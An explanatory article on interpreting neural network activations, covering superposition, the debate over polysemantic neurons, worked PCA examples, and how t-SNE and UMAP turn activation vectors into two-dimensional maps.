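# Interpreting the internal states of neural networks by reducing their activations to two dimensions

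## Why is the inside of a large network hard for people to read?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the outputs are good enough, so people do not write the rules the network follows. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the trained network is doing. A common first step is to record its internal state for many inputs, reduce each state to two numbers, and plot each pair as a dot on a plane. Reducing the states to fewer numbers is called dimensionality reduction.

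It is a crude thing to do to a system of that size, and the reasons for doing it lie in the raw material.

### One input, followed through

We can work out a small enough network on paper. In this example, the input is two numbers, 1 and 2, and the first layer has three neurons, A, B and C. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neuron A has weights 1 and 0.5, so it outputs 1 + 1 = 2. Neuron B has weights 1 and −1, so its sum is −1 and it outputs 0. Neuron C has weights −0.5 and 1, so it outputs 1.5.

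The number that one neuron outputs for one input is its activation. The list of all activations at one layer, here [2, 0, 1.5], is that layer's activation vector for the input. The second layer takes this list as its input. If it has two neurons, D with weights 1, 2 and −1 and E with weights 0.5, 1 and 1, its activation vector is [0.5, 2.5]. A different input gives different vectors. If the input is 2 and 1, for example, the first layer produces [2.5, 1, 0].

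If each of the three neurons in the first layer has its own axis, every activation vector is a point in a three-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. The two inputs above are about 1.9 units apart in this space. Every plotting method starts by treating states as points, because we can then see which ones are close together.

Real layers are much wider. InceptionV1, the image classifier that won a well-known recognition contest in 2014, has layers whose activation vectors contain up to 512 numbers, according to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). One photograph also produces hundreds of these vectors per layer, because the network applies the same neurons to each overlapping patch of the image.

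Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the design used by nearly all of them, each token has a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it, so the stream carries everything the layers pass to one another. In LLaMA-7B, a fairly small model by present standards, the vector is 4,096 numbers long. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, recorded vectors at six points in each of the model's 32 blocks. That comes to 786,432 numbers for one token, and about 1.6 billion for a passage of 2,048 tokens.

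In transformers, "neuron" has a narrower meaning, a unit inside the MLP, which is the part of each block that processes every token separately. The 4,096 positions of the residual stream are also axes of an activation space, but they are not neurons in this sense, and the difference matters for the dispute described below.

### Why full access is not understanding

Anyone who has a network's weights can record every activation, switch off any neuron, and rerun the same input as often as they like, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Yet Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers know the exact arithmetic of a trained network and still do not know why it produces the behaviour they see.

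In the toy network, the formula for neuron C is simple enough to serve as an explanation, since it shows that C is active when the second input is more than half the first. The formula for a neuron thirty layers deep is just as easy to write out, but its inputs are thousands of other activations, and reading it doesn't help a person understand what the neuron does. They would want a description that is much shorter than the computation and still lets them predict what the network will do with a new input.

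Progress on such descriptions has been slow. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had moved from its long-standing aim of fully understanding network mechanisms to nearer-term safety work. One reason was that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so inspecting their activations directly is more urgent.

### Numbers without units, meanings without addresses

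Besides being numerous, activations are hard to read because they have no units, unlike a thermometer reading in degrees. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* calls activation vectors "unitless numbers", and the toy network shows how little the size of one activation means alone. Doubling the incoming weights of neuron C raises its activation for the first input from 1.5 to 3. If its outgoing weights are also halved, D and E still output 0.5 and 2.5. Two networks can therefore behave identically on every input and have quite different numbers inside.

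A single meaning can also be spread across several neurons. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Someone who watched only neuron 1 would see it fire for both cats and chairs and conclude that it was broken. The 2019 atlas article compares neurons to letters. All English text can be written with the alphabet, but a reader learns more about what English can express by looking at words.

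*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, explanations based on single neurons were less complete and harder for people to understand than explanations based on principal components. Principal components are the combinations of neurons along which the activations vary most.

If combinations of neurons carry the meaning, researchers can look for directions in activation space. They call a property of the input that the network represents a feature, and they commonly assume that each feature corresponds to a direction. Suppose a three-neuron network's activations, averaged over many inputs about cats, are [0.8, 0, 0.35]. The arrow from the origin to that point is a candidate "cat direction", and a new activation vector that points the same way is evidence that the input concerns cats. Researchers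 train simple models, called probes, to read one property from activation vectors in this way. Under the same assumption, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. In the best-known example, which Ning and colleagues trace to work on word vectors in 2013, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

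The assumption is useful but probably not quite true. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) tested it by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs and watching how the behaviour changes. Hewitt found a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it is added. Two vectors that each steered well for one task could also, when added together, steer for an unrelated third task. Hewitt found these vectors by optimisation and rejects the objection that a network might never produce them by itself, but grants that some directions may behave as the assumption requires. Probes often work well, but a direction that works as a label at one strength may not keep its meaning at another.

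### More features than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model seems to use far more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small trained networks can store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly but not exactly perpendicular, which is called superposition.

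*Math for AI safety* (2026) gives an example with five features in a plane, represented by arrows of length 1 that point to the corners of a regular pentagon, so neighbours are 72° apart. When features 1 and 2 are both on, the activation vector is the sum of their arrows. Projecting that sum onto arrow 1 to read off feature 1 should give 1, but it gives 1 + cos 72°, or about 1.31. The extra 0.31 is interference from feature 2. The error is larger when features 1 and 3 are on, because their arrows are 144° apart and the reading for feature 1 is only 0.19. With all five on, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero.

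So the scheme works only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. A network can then also remove the false readings that features cause in one another. When only feature 1 is active, its two neighbours each give a false reading of 0.31. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and sets negative results to zero, the false readings vanish, but the true one shrinks from 1 to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same tradeoff in trained toy models, where a nonlinear step suppresses the small interference but also shrinks the real values.

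The number of almost-perpendicular directions in a layer grows exponentially with the layer's width. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, a space of $n$ dimensions holds at least $e^{c\varepsilon^2 n}$ unit vectors whose pairwise cosines are at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, where $c$ is a fixed constant. This gives the network room for many more features, but it also means a reader can no longer find them by counting axes.

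Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to undo the packing. This second network rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The features are easier to name, but the output is still large. Anthropic researchers noted in June 2026 that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations to interpret.

### The dispute over single neurons

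For several years, most of the field considered it settled that single neurons are the wrong thing to look at. The standard example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) used it to introduce the claim that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. As recently as August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson started from the same view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The usual explanation was superposition, in which the directions that represent features overlap, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. If two features are at right angles to each other but turned 45° from the axes of two neurons, both neurons will respond to both features even though the features don't overlap.

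In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread their own evidence. Cammarata had helped to find the original examples, and now attributed the muddle in InceptionV1's last layer to flaws in the network's architecture and to weak tools. When the network is retrained at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In Cammarata's view, much of what looks like mixing is a neuron extending its original job to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters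 "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary, and says the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one thing. The last caveat is important because the disagreement is partly about what counts as one thing.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a less subjective way to judge whether a neuron mixes unrelated concepts. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so one can examine what it contributes as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". Neurons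 contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. Neurons do fire on unrelated inputs, but this result makes that much less of a problem for interpretation.

Other results support this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoder features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of one Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They acknowledge that some neurons really are mixed.

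This seems to make a large network less easy to read than the headline suggests. The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% allowance to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model must keep falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increases, but the number it must keep for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That is too many labels for a person to read for each token, even if every label is clean.

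The findings also cover only MLP neurons, not the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the stream, where the need for compression is greater, but none in the neurons. Many plots of language models use vectors from the stream, so there is still reason to plot them even if Cammarata is right.

### From thousands of numbers to a dot

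The remaining obstacle is that people can see patterns easily in two dimensions and with some effort in three. Plotting every pair of axes in LLaMA-7B's residual stream would take 8,386,560 scatterplots, and a pattern that runs along a combination of many axes might not show up in any of them.

Dimensionality reduction converts all 4,096 numbers in each vector to two, chosen to preserve some relation among the vectors. Depending on the method, this relation may be the overall spread of the points or which points are neighbours. Two numbers cannot hold everything that 4,096 did, so every such map drops or distorts something. But the map shows thousands of states at once, so a person can notice a cluster, a path or a stray point without knowing beforehand what to look for. Some maps also include pictures. Activation atlases, for example, use them to show what an image classifier recognises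 in each region.

To interpret such a map, a reader has to know what each dot represents, which varies between published plots. Writing the toy network's first layer as a table shows the options.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 2) | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Input (2, 1) | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 2.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A dot usually represents one row of such a table, which corresponds to a single input, image patch or token. Two dots close together then suggest that the network was in a similar state for both.

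A dot can also represent a column of the activation matrix, which corresponds to one neuron. Nearby dots are then neurons that were active on the same inputs. Researchers plot the features of a sparse autoencoder similarly, with one dot per feature, placed according to its direction in activation space. A cluster on this kind of map is a group of related neurons or features, and does not show how many inputs resemble one another.

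A dot may also be the average of many rows, such as those for every input about cats or every passage in which a model's character is angry. Averaging produces a map with one labelled dot per concept, but it hides how much the rows vary. If a model represents cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as metaphors in three separate regions, the average falls somewhere between them, possibly where no input lands. This happens even in the toy network, where no pair of inputs produces the average vector [2.25, 0.5, 0.75].

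## How does a linear projection turn activations into a flat picture?

A linear projection is the simplest way to replace a long activation vector with two numbers. It takes two weighted sums of the vector's entries, one for the dot's horizontal position and one for its vertical position, and uses the same two sets of weights for every vector. With weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the toy network's activation vector [2, 0, 1.5] becomes the dot (2, 1.5). These weights plot neuron A horizontally and neuron C vertically, and ignore B. Changing the horizontal weights to (0.6, 0.8, 0) mixes A with B and moves the dot to (1.2, 1.5).

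A set of weights is also a direction in activation space, and the weighted sum measures how far a vector extends along it. When the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the plot, like a shadow, shows the cloud of points exactly as it looks from one side, without depth.

Principal component analysis, or PCA, chooses the weights that spread the dots out most. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) point out that no other linear map to two dimensions keeps more of the data's variance or lets one rebuild the original vectors with less error. The method dates from 1901, but the earliest two-dimensional PCA plot they could find is from 1960 and shows the shell measurements of 48 turtles.

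### PCA by hand

Suppose a layer has three neurons whose outputs can be negative, and we record six activation vectors: (3, 3, 0), (−3, −3, 0), (1, −1, 0), (−1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0, −0.5).

The first step is to centre the vectors by subtracting their average from each one. Their average here is (0, 0, 0), so centring leaves them unchanged.

Next we form the covariance matrix, which has one row and one column per neuron. Its diagonal holds each neuron's variance, which is the sum of its squared activations divided by one less than the number of vectors. For the first neuron that is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/5 = 4. The other entries measure how two neurons vary together. For the first two neurons, we multiply their activations for each vector and add the products to get 9 + 9 − 1 − 1 = 16, then divide by 5 to get 3.2. The third neuron is active only when the other two are at zero, so its covariance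 with each of them is zero.

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}4 & 3.2 & 0\\ 3.2 & 4 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

For any direction $v$ of length 1, the variance of the projected points is $v^{\top}Sv$. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that the direction with the largest variance must satisfy $Sv=\lambda v$, which makes it an eigenvector of $S$. Multiplying an eigenvector by $S$ stretches it without turning it, and the stretching factor $\lambda$, its eigenvalue, equals the variance in that direction. In our example, $S$ maps (1, 1, 0) to (7.2, 7.2, 0), so the variance in that direction is 7.2. The eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another, and PCA ranks them by eigenvalue.

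| Axis | Direction | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 7.2 | 88.9% |
| 2 | (1, −1, 0)/√2 | 0.8 | 9.9% |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 1.2% |

To draw the plot, we use each vector's weighted sums for the first two axes as its coordinates. The vector (3, 3, 0) lands at (6/√2, 0), or about (4.24, 0), and (−3, −3, 0) lands at about (−4.24, 0). The vectors (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0) land at about (0, 1.41) and (0, −1.41). The last two vectors land at (0, 0).

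Researchers usually report the explained variance alongside such a plot. It is the sum of the eigenvalues of the axes kept, divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues, which here is (7.2 + 0.8)/8.1, or 98.8%. Even a plot with this much of the variance can omit a difference that determines the network's answer. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has weights (0, 0, 20) and outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative. It outputs 10 for (0, 0, 0.5) and 0 for (0, 0, −0.5). If that neuron decides whether the network answers "cat" or "dog", the two activations lead to different answers but appear at the same point in the plot.

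### High variance in a real model

Something similar happens outside made-up examples. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) studied GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 whose residual stream is 768 numbers long. After one of its early blocks, two axes held 90% of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot would appear to lose little. Salfati then ran the model with the vectors in six middle blocks projected onto their leading axes. With eight axes, which keep about 95% of the variance, the geometric mean of the probability that GPT-2 gave to the correct next token fell from 1 in 47 to 1 in 3,441. With 256 axes, which keep about 99.9% of the variance, it was still only 1 in 145.

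The measurement is more convincing than Salfati's explanation of it. Salfati defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to changes along it, and finds that sensitivity is roughly equal for all 768 axes. Importance would then be as concentrated as variance, and eight axes should have done fairly well. A likelier reason they didn't is that a few extreme vectors supply most of GPT-2's variance, so the leading axes describe those vectors and carry little information about ordinary tokens.

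Even without extreme vectors, a PCA plot will tend to leave out features that have a small variance, including some that matter to the computation. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that networks tend to represent simpler features more strongly than complex ones, partly because they learn the simpler ones earlier. A feature's variance can therefore be small even when the network relies on it.

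### What a reader can take from the plot

A PCA plot is still easier to reason about than most, because its axes are fixed directions. If two dots are 3 units apart, their activation vectors are at least 3 units apart, since the squared distance in activation space is the squared distance on the plot plus the squared distance along the dropped directions. A clear gap between two groups of dots is therefore a real gap in activation space. But overlapping dots may represent identical states or states that differ only in a dropped direction, and you can't tell which from the plot alone.

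We can plot new data on the same axes by subtracting the old average and taking the same two weighted sums, which leaves the existing dots where they are. Ning and colleagues reuse fitted axes to compare experimental conditions in one frame. Adding a given steering vector to any state moves its dot the same distance in the same direction, wherever the dot starts. But the axes were fitted to the original data, so they can miss large differences in new data. If our example network later produced the vector (0, 0, 50), a hundred times longer than anything seen in that direction, its dot would sit at the centre of the plot, with nothing to show that the vector was unusual.

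Which side of the picture is left and which is right is arbitrary, because multiplying an eigenvector by −1 gives an equally good eigenvector. Two programs can therefore draw mirror images of the same data. To find out what an axis measures, one has to look at its weights. Jolliffe and Cadima do this for nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth. All the weights on the first axis have the same sign, so it measures overall size. The second axis contrasts length with height and width. This is much harder with activations, because an axis can have sizeable weights on thousands of neurons.

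Researchers can also use more than the first two axes. Ning and colleagues kept six and plotted all 15 pairs. The Grand Tour is an animation that smoothly rotates the data through many projections.

### How preparation changes the picture

PCA ranks directions by variance, so anything that changes the size of the numbers can change the plot. The table below shows the results of PCA on the same six vectors prepared in different ways.

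| Preparation | Shares of the three axes | Pair that lands on one dot |
|---|---|---|
| Centred only | 88.9%, 9.9%, 1.2% | (0, 0, ±0.5) |
| Third activation multiplied by 10 | 55.6%, 40.0%, 4.4% | ±(1, −1, 0) |
| Each neuron divided by its standard deviation | 60.0%, 33.3%, 6.7% | ±(1, −1, 0) |
| Each vector scaled to length 1 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | Not determined |
| 10 added to the third activation, no centring | 93.8%, 5.6%, 0.6% | ±(1, −1, 0) |
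| One extra vector, (0, 0, 100) | 99.5%, 0.4%, under 0.1% | ±(1, −1, 0) |

Multiplying the third activation by 10 can change which pairs merge in a PCA plot. Smaller outgoing weights can cancel the effect on the network's answers, as with neuron C in the toy network, so two networks that give the same answers can produce different plots. Jolliffe and Cadima describe the usual remedy for data with mixed units, which is to divide each variable by its standard deviation. Such rescaling then no longer affects the plot, but a neuron that barely varies counts as much as one that varies a great deal.

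Scaling each vector to length 1, by contrast, treats every vector separately and keeps only its direction. Ning and colleagues used it because vectors in later layers are longer, and without scaling, those layers dominated the variation. Scaling discards any information carried by length. In the six-vector example, it also gives all three axes equal variance, so no plane is better than any other, and the one that appears depends on how the software breaks the tie. Real data rarely produce an exact tie, but when two eigenvalues are close, a small change in the data can rotate the corresponding axes.

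Centring matters when the cloud of points lies far from the origin. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (Honeine, 2014) gives the relation $C_c=C-\mu\mu^{\top}$, where $C_c$ is the covariance matrix, $C$ is the same matrix computed without centring, and $\mu$ is the average vector. Without centring, the first axis tends to point from the origin towards the middle of the cloud, which describes what the states have in common. In the table's uncentred case, the three axes are the same, but the third neuron moves from last place to first, so a plot of two axes loses a different pair. Percentages from uncentred PCA are shares of total squared length, so they are not comparable with ordinary explained variance. Ning and colleagues deliberately left out centring to keep the origin in place, which is sensible for someone who thinks of features as directions from the origin, as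 long as the caption mentions it.

The last row of the table has the highest explained variance, 99.95%, but the least useful plot. The extra vector is about 100 units from the other six, which all fall within a patch 1 unit wide.

Much the same happens in language models, especially at the first token of a text, where the vectors are unusually long. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that a single axis held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Leaving out the first position, the standard fix, reduced that share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. A high percentage of explained variance can also be misleading, since a sparse autoencoder trained on the Qwen model explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside the dominant axis. A researcher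 who plots such data should look at the first few eigenvalues separately and be suspicious if one accounts for nearly all the variance.

### Axes chosen from labels

A researcher who already knows which difference to look for can use labeled examples, rather than variance, to choose an axis. In the six-vector example, we can label (0, 0, 0.5) "cat" and (0, 0, −0.5) "dog" and subtract the dog vector from the cat vector. The result, (0, 0, 1), separates the two and is the direction that PCA ranked last. With many examples per label, the researcher can subtract one group's average from the other's, or train a probe and use its weights as the axis.

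Subtracting one activation vector from another gives an axis that separates the two, even if their labels were assigned by tossing a coin. Adding more vectors may not fix this, because activations have so many dimensions. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a flat boundary can divide $d+1$ points in every possible way, barring special arrangements such as three points on a line. With 4,096 dimensions, 4,097 randomly labelled activation vectors can therefore look like two cleanly separated groups. To tell a real difference from an accident, we have to fix the axis and then test it on vectors that weren't used to choose it.

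In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) used both PCA and probes to test whether a model's activations reveal when it learned about someone. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts about famous people, one set after another, with each person's name replaced by a made-up alias. In a version with two sets, the activations for the two groups of aliases overlapped completely on the first two PCA axes, which together held less than 13% of the variance. In the six-set version, however, probes told the first set from the last with over 90% accuracy on aliases left out of their training. With shuffled labels, the accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing.

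The horizontal axis of their main plot also comes from labels. They averaged the activation vectors for each of the six sets, subtracted the sixth average from the first, and averaged that difference over two training runs and four test questions. This axis will place the first and last sets at opposite ends whether or not the model records anything about order, so the positions of those two sets are weak evidence that it does. The four sets in between are better evidence, and they line up in the order of training. All six sets from two further runs, which were not used to build the axis, also line up in that order. Most other pairs of sets gave an axis with the same ordering, but axes built from the first and second sets, or the second and third, put a few neighbours in the wrong order.

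An explained-variance figure depends on which data it is measured on, so a reader should check. In the same study, Krasheninnikov and colleagues applied PCA to the six averages alone, and two axes held 82% of the variance among those averages. The same plane held 1.13% of the variance among individual activation vectors. The six labelled averages form a clear curve, but the thousands of activation vectors behind them overlap heavily.

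Methods trained on labels are generally better than PCA at finding a known concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that PCA did worse than most other methods in benchmarks of concept detection and steering, and usually trails even simple methods trained on labels. It suggests that this is partly because PCA's axes must be perpendicular, while the features often overlap. PCA's advantage is that it can find patterns nobody thought to label.

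An axis can also come from a theory about the network. For example, someone who believes that the next-layer neuron with weights (0, 0, 20) decides between "cat" and "dog" could use those weights as the axis without looking at any activations. A clean separation would then support the theory, because the data didn't influence the axis. In most cases, though, the researcher has tried several theories or adjusted one after seeing a plot, so the axis needs to be tested on fresh data, just like one built from labels.

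## How do t-SNE and UMAP draw maps of neighbouring activations?

A linear projection onto a plane can put distant clusters of activation vectors on top of one another. Suppose a layer's activations form ten clusters, each a ball of radius 0.25 whose centre lies on its own axis, 1 unit from the origin. Any two centres are 1.41 apart, so the balls are well separated, but no plane shows all ten separately. If we plot the first two axes, the other eight clusters all land on the origin. If we choose a plane in which the ten centres form an even ring, neighbouring centres are only 0.28 apart and the clusters overlap.

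A page has plenty of room for ten separate discs, but to use it we have to place the dots freely instead of computing each dot's position as a weighted sum of activations. The two most popular methods for this, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep each vector's nearest neighbours near it on the map. They give little weight to the distances between vectors that are far apart.

Curved data raise the same problem. *FUnc-SNE* (Lambert, Couplet and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a flat sheet bent into an S in three dimensions. PCA keeps the S shape but squeezes the width of the sheet, so some dots land beside dots that weren't their neighbours in the original data. t-SNE mostly keeps the neighbourhoods but distorts the overall shape, and it tears the sheet in places that depend on the settings.

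### t-SNE turns distances into probabilities

t-SNE is short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. The method converts distances in activation space into probabilities, does the same for distances on the map, and moves the dots to make the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008, *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*).

For activation vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, the first set starts from

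$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

This is the chance of picking $x_j$ as a random neighbour of $x_i$ when we favour close vectors according to a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve of width $\sigma_i$. Suppose vector A has two neighbours, B at squared distance 1 and C at squared distance 4, and $2\sigma_A^2 = 1$. The two exponentials are $e^{-1}=0.368$ and $e^{-4}=0.018$. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.953 for B and 0.047 for C. C is twice as far away as B but about twenty times less likely to be picked.

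Each vector has its own width, because a width that suits a dense region would leave a vector in a sparse region with almost no neighbours. The user sets a single number, the perplexity, and the program searches for the width that gives each vector that perplexity. Perplexity is $2^{H}$, where $H=-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$ is the entropy of the probabilities, and is roughly a smooth count of neighbours. Two equally likely neighbours give a perplexity of 2. In our example it is 1.21, because B has nearly all the probability. If the user had set it to 1.5, the program would have widened the curve until twice the squared width was about 1.65, and the probabilities would be 0.86 and 0.14.

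Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values for the perplexity. Most current software uses 30 by default, according to *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (Böhm, Berens and Kobak, 2020). To save time, the software considers only the 90 vectors nearest to each one (three times the perplexity) and sets the other probabilities to zero.

The search for a width removes information about density. If every distance in a cluster were ten times larger, the program would choose widths ten times larger and get the same probabilities, so a cluster's size on the map is a poor guide to its spread in activation space. Adding a constant to the squared distances also leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, adding 10 makes the squared distances from A 11 for B and 14 for C. The extra factor $e^{-10}$ cancels, so the probabilities are still 0.953 and 0.047, although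 B and C are now almost equally far from A. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) use this property in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* to prove that barely separated data can produce a sharply clustered map.

The probabilities also depend on where we start. Let the squared distance between B and C be 5, and keep the same width for all three vectors. Seen from C, A is the nearest neighbour and has probability 0.731, but seen from A, C has only 0.047. The program averages the two directions and divides by the number of vectors, $n$:

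$$p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}.$$

This gives 0.322 for A and B, 0.130 for A and C, and 0.048 for B and C. Counted in both directions, the pairs add up to 1. The averaging guarantees that even an outlier's probabilities add up to more than $1/2n$. Otherwise, they could all be so small that its dot could sit almost anywhere without worsening the map's fit.

### The crowding problem

t-SNE's predecessor, SNE, used a Gaussian curve for distances on the map as well in 2002. Its points bunched up in the middle because a plane has too little room for all the points that should be a moderate distance away.

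If the vectors around A fill ten dimensions evenly, doubling the radius of a ball around A multiplies its volume by 1,024, so for every vector within distance 1 of A there are 1,023 between distance 1 and distance 2. On a plane, doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by only four, so for every vector within distance 1 there is room for only three between distance 1 and distance 2. If the map shows the closest neighbours at the right distance, it has to place most of the moderately distant ones much too far out. Under a Gaussian curve, each of those dots is then pulled slightly inwards, and there are so many of them that their combined pull squeezes the map towards its centre and closes the gaps between clusters.

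The remedy in t-SNE is to use a different curve on the map. If $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two dots, their similarity is

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+d_{ij}^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+d_{kl}^2)^{-1}}.$$

This curve is a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives t-SNE its "t". It has a heavy tail, so it falls off slowly at large distances. If we ignore the sum in the denominator, two dots with a similarity of 0.368 are 1 unit apart under the Gaussian $e^{-d^2}$ and 1.31 units apart under the t-distribution. For a similarity of 0.018, the distances are 2 and 7.3. The t-distribution therefore keeps close neighbours close but places moderately distant vectors much farther apart, which partly explains the white space between clusters on a t-SNE map.

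### How t-SNE moves the dots

The program measures the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$C=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

t-SNE penalises separating neighbours more than placing non-neighbours close together. A pair of neighbours that the map has separated, with $p=0.1$ and $q=0.01$, adds 0.23 to the loss. A pair of non-neighbours that the map has placed close together, with $p=0.01$ and $q=0.1$, adds −0.023. The second mistake increases the loss only indirectly, because the $q$ values must add up to 1 and a higher $q$ for this pair leaves less for the others.

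Gradient descent reduces the cost in small steps. The gradient for dot $y_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i}=4\sum_j(p_{ij}-q_{ij})(1+d_{ij}^2)^{-1}(y_i-y_j),$$

and each step moves the dot in the opposite direction. Every pair behaves as if a spring joined it, pulling when $p$ is larger than $q$ and pushing when it is smaller. If A, B and C start at equal distances on the map, each pair has a $q$ of 0.167. A and B, with a $p$ of 0.322, move towards each other. C moves away from both, and the push between B and C is the stronger one.

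Van der Maaten and Hinton started the dots in a tiny random cloud and ran 1,000 steps. For the first 50, they multiplied every $p$ by 4, which they call early exaggeration. Böhm and colleagues report that current software multiplies by 12 for the first 250 steps. Because the $q$ values still add up to 1, they cannot match the inflated $p$ values, and attraction dominates. Similar dots gather in tight clumps with empty space around them, and whole clumps can move past one another before the layout settles.

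Many t-SNE maps are made from data already reduced with PCA, a linear method. Van der Maaten and Hinton first reduced their data to 30 dimensions this way, which saves time and removes some noise, and keeping 50 to 100 is now common. Lambert and colleagues say that reducing to 50 usually makes no visible difference, but that the internal states of deep networks are a frequent exception because they often contain little redundancy that a linear method can remove. PCA may therefore discard a feature with small variance before t-SNE starts, and changing the perplexity cannot recover it.

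### UMAP builds a graph and lays it out

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) from topology, assuming that the data lie evenly on a curved surface. Real data look uneven, so UMAP stretches or shrinks distances around each vector until its neighbourhood looks evenly filled. The program builds a graph that links each vector to its neighbours, then arranges the graph on the plane.

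It first finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each vector $x_i$, where $k$ is 15 by default. It records the distance to the nearest one, $\rho_i$, and gives the link to each neighbour $x_j$ a weight of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\,d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right).$$

UMAP sets the local scale $\sigma_i$ so that the $k$ weights add up to $\log_2 k$. Suppose $k$ is 4 and the neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 2 and 3. Subtracting the nearest distance leaves excess distances of 0, 1, 1 and 2. If $s = e^{-1/\sigma_i}$, the weights are 1, $s$, $s$ and $s^2$, and they must add up to $\log_2 4 = 2$. Solving $1+2s+s^2=2$ gives $s \approx 0.414$ and a local scale of about 1.13, so the weights are about 1, 0.414, 0.414 and 0.172.

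A vector's nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1, however far away it is. This keeps every vector connected to at least one other, but it also gives outliers a full-strength link to their nearest neighbour.

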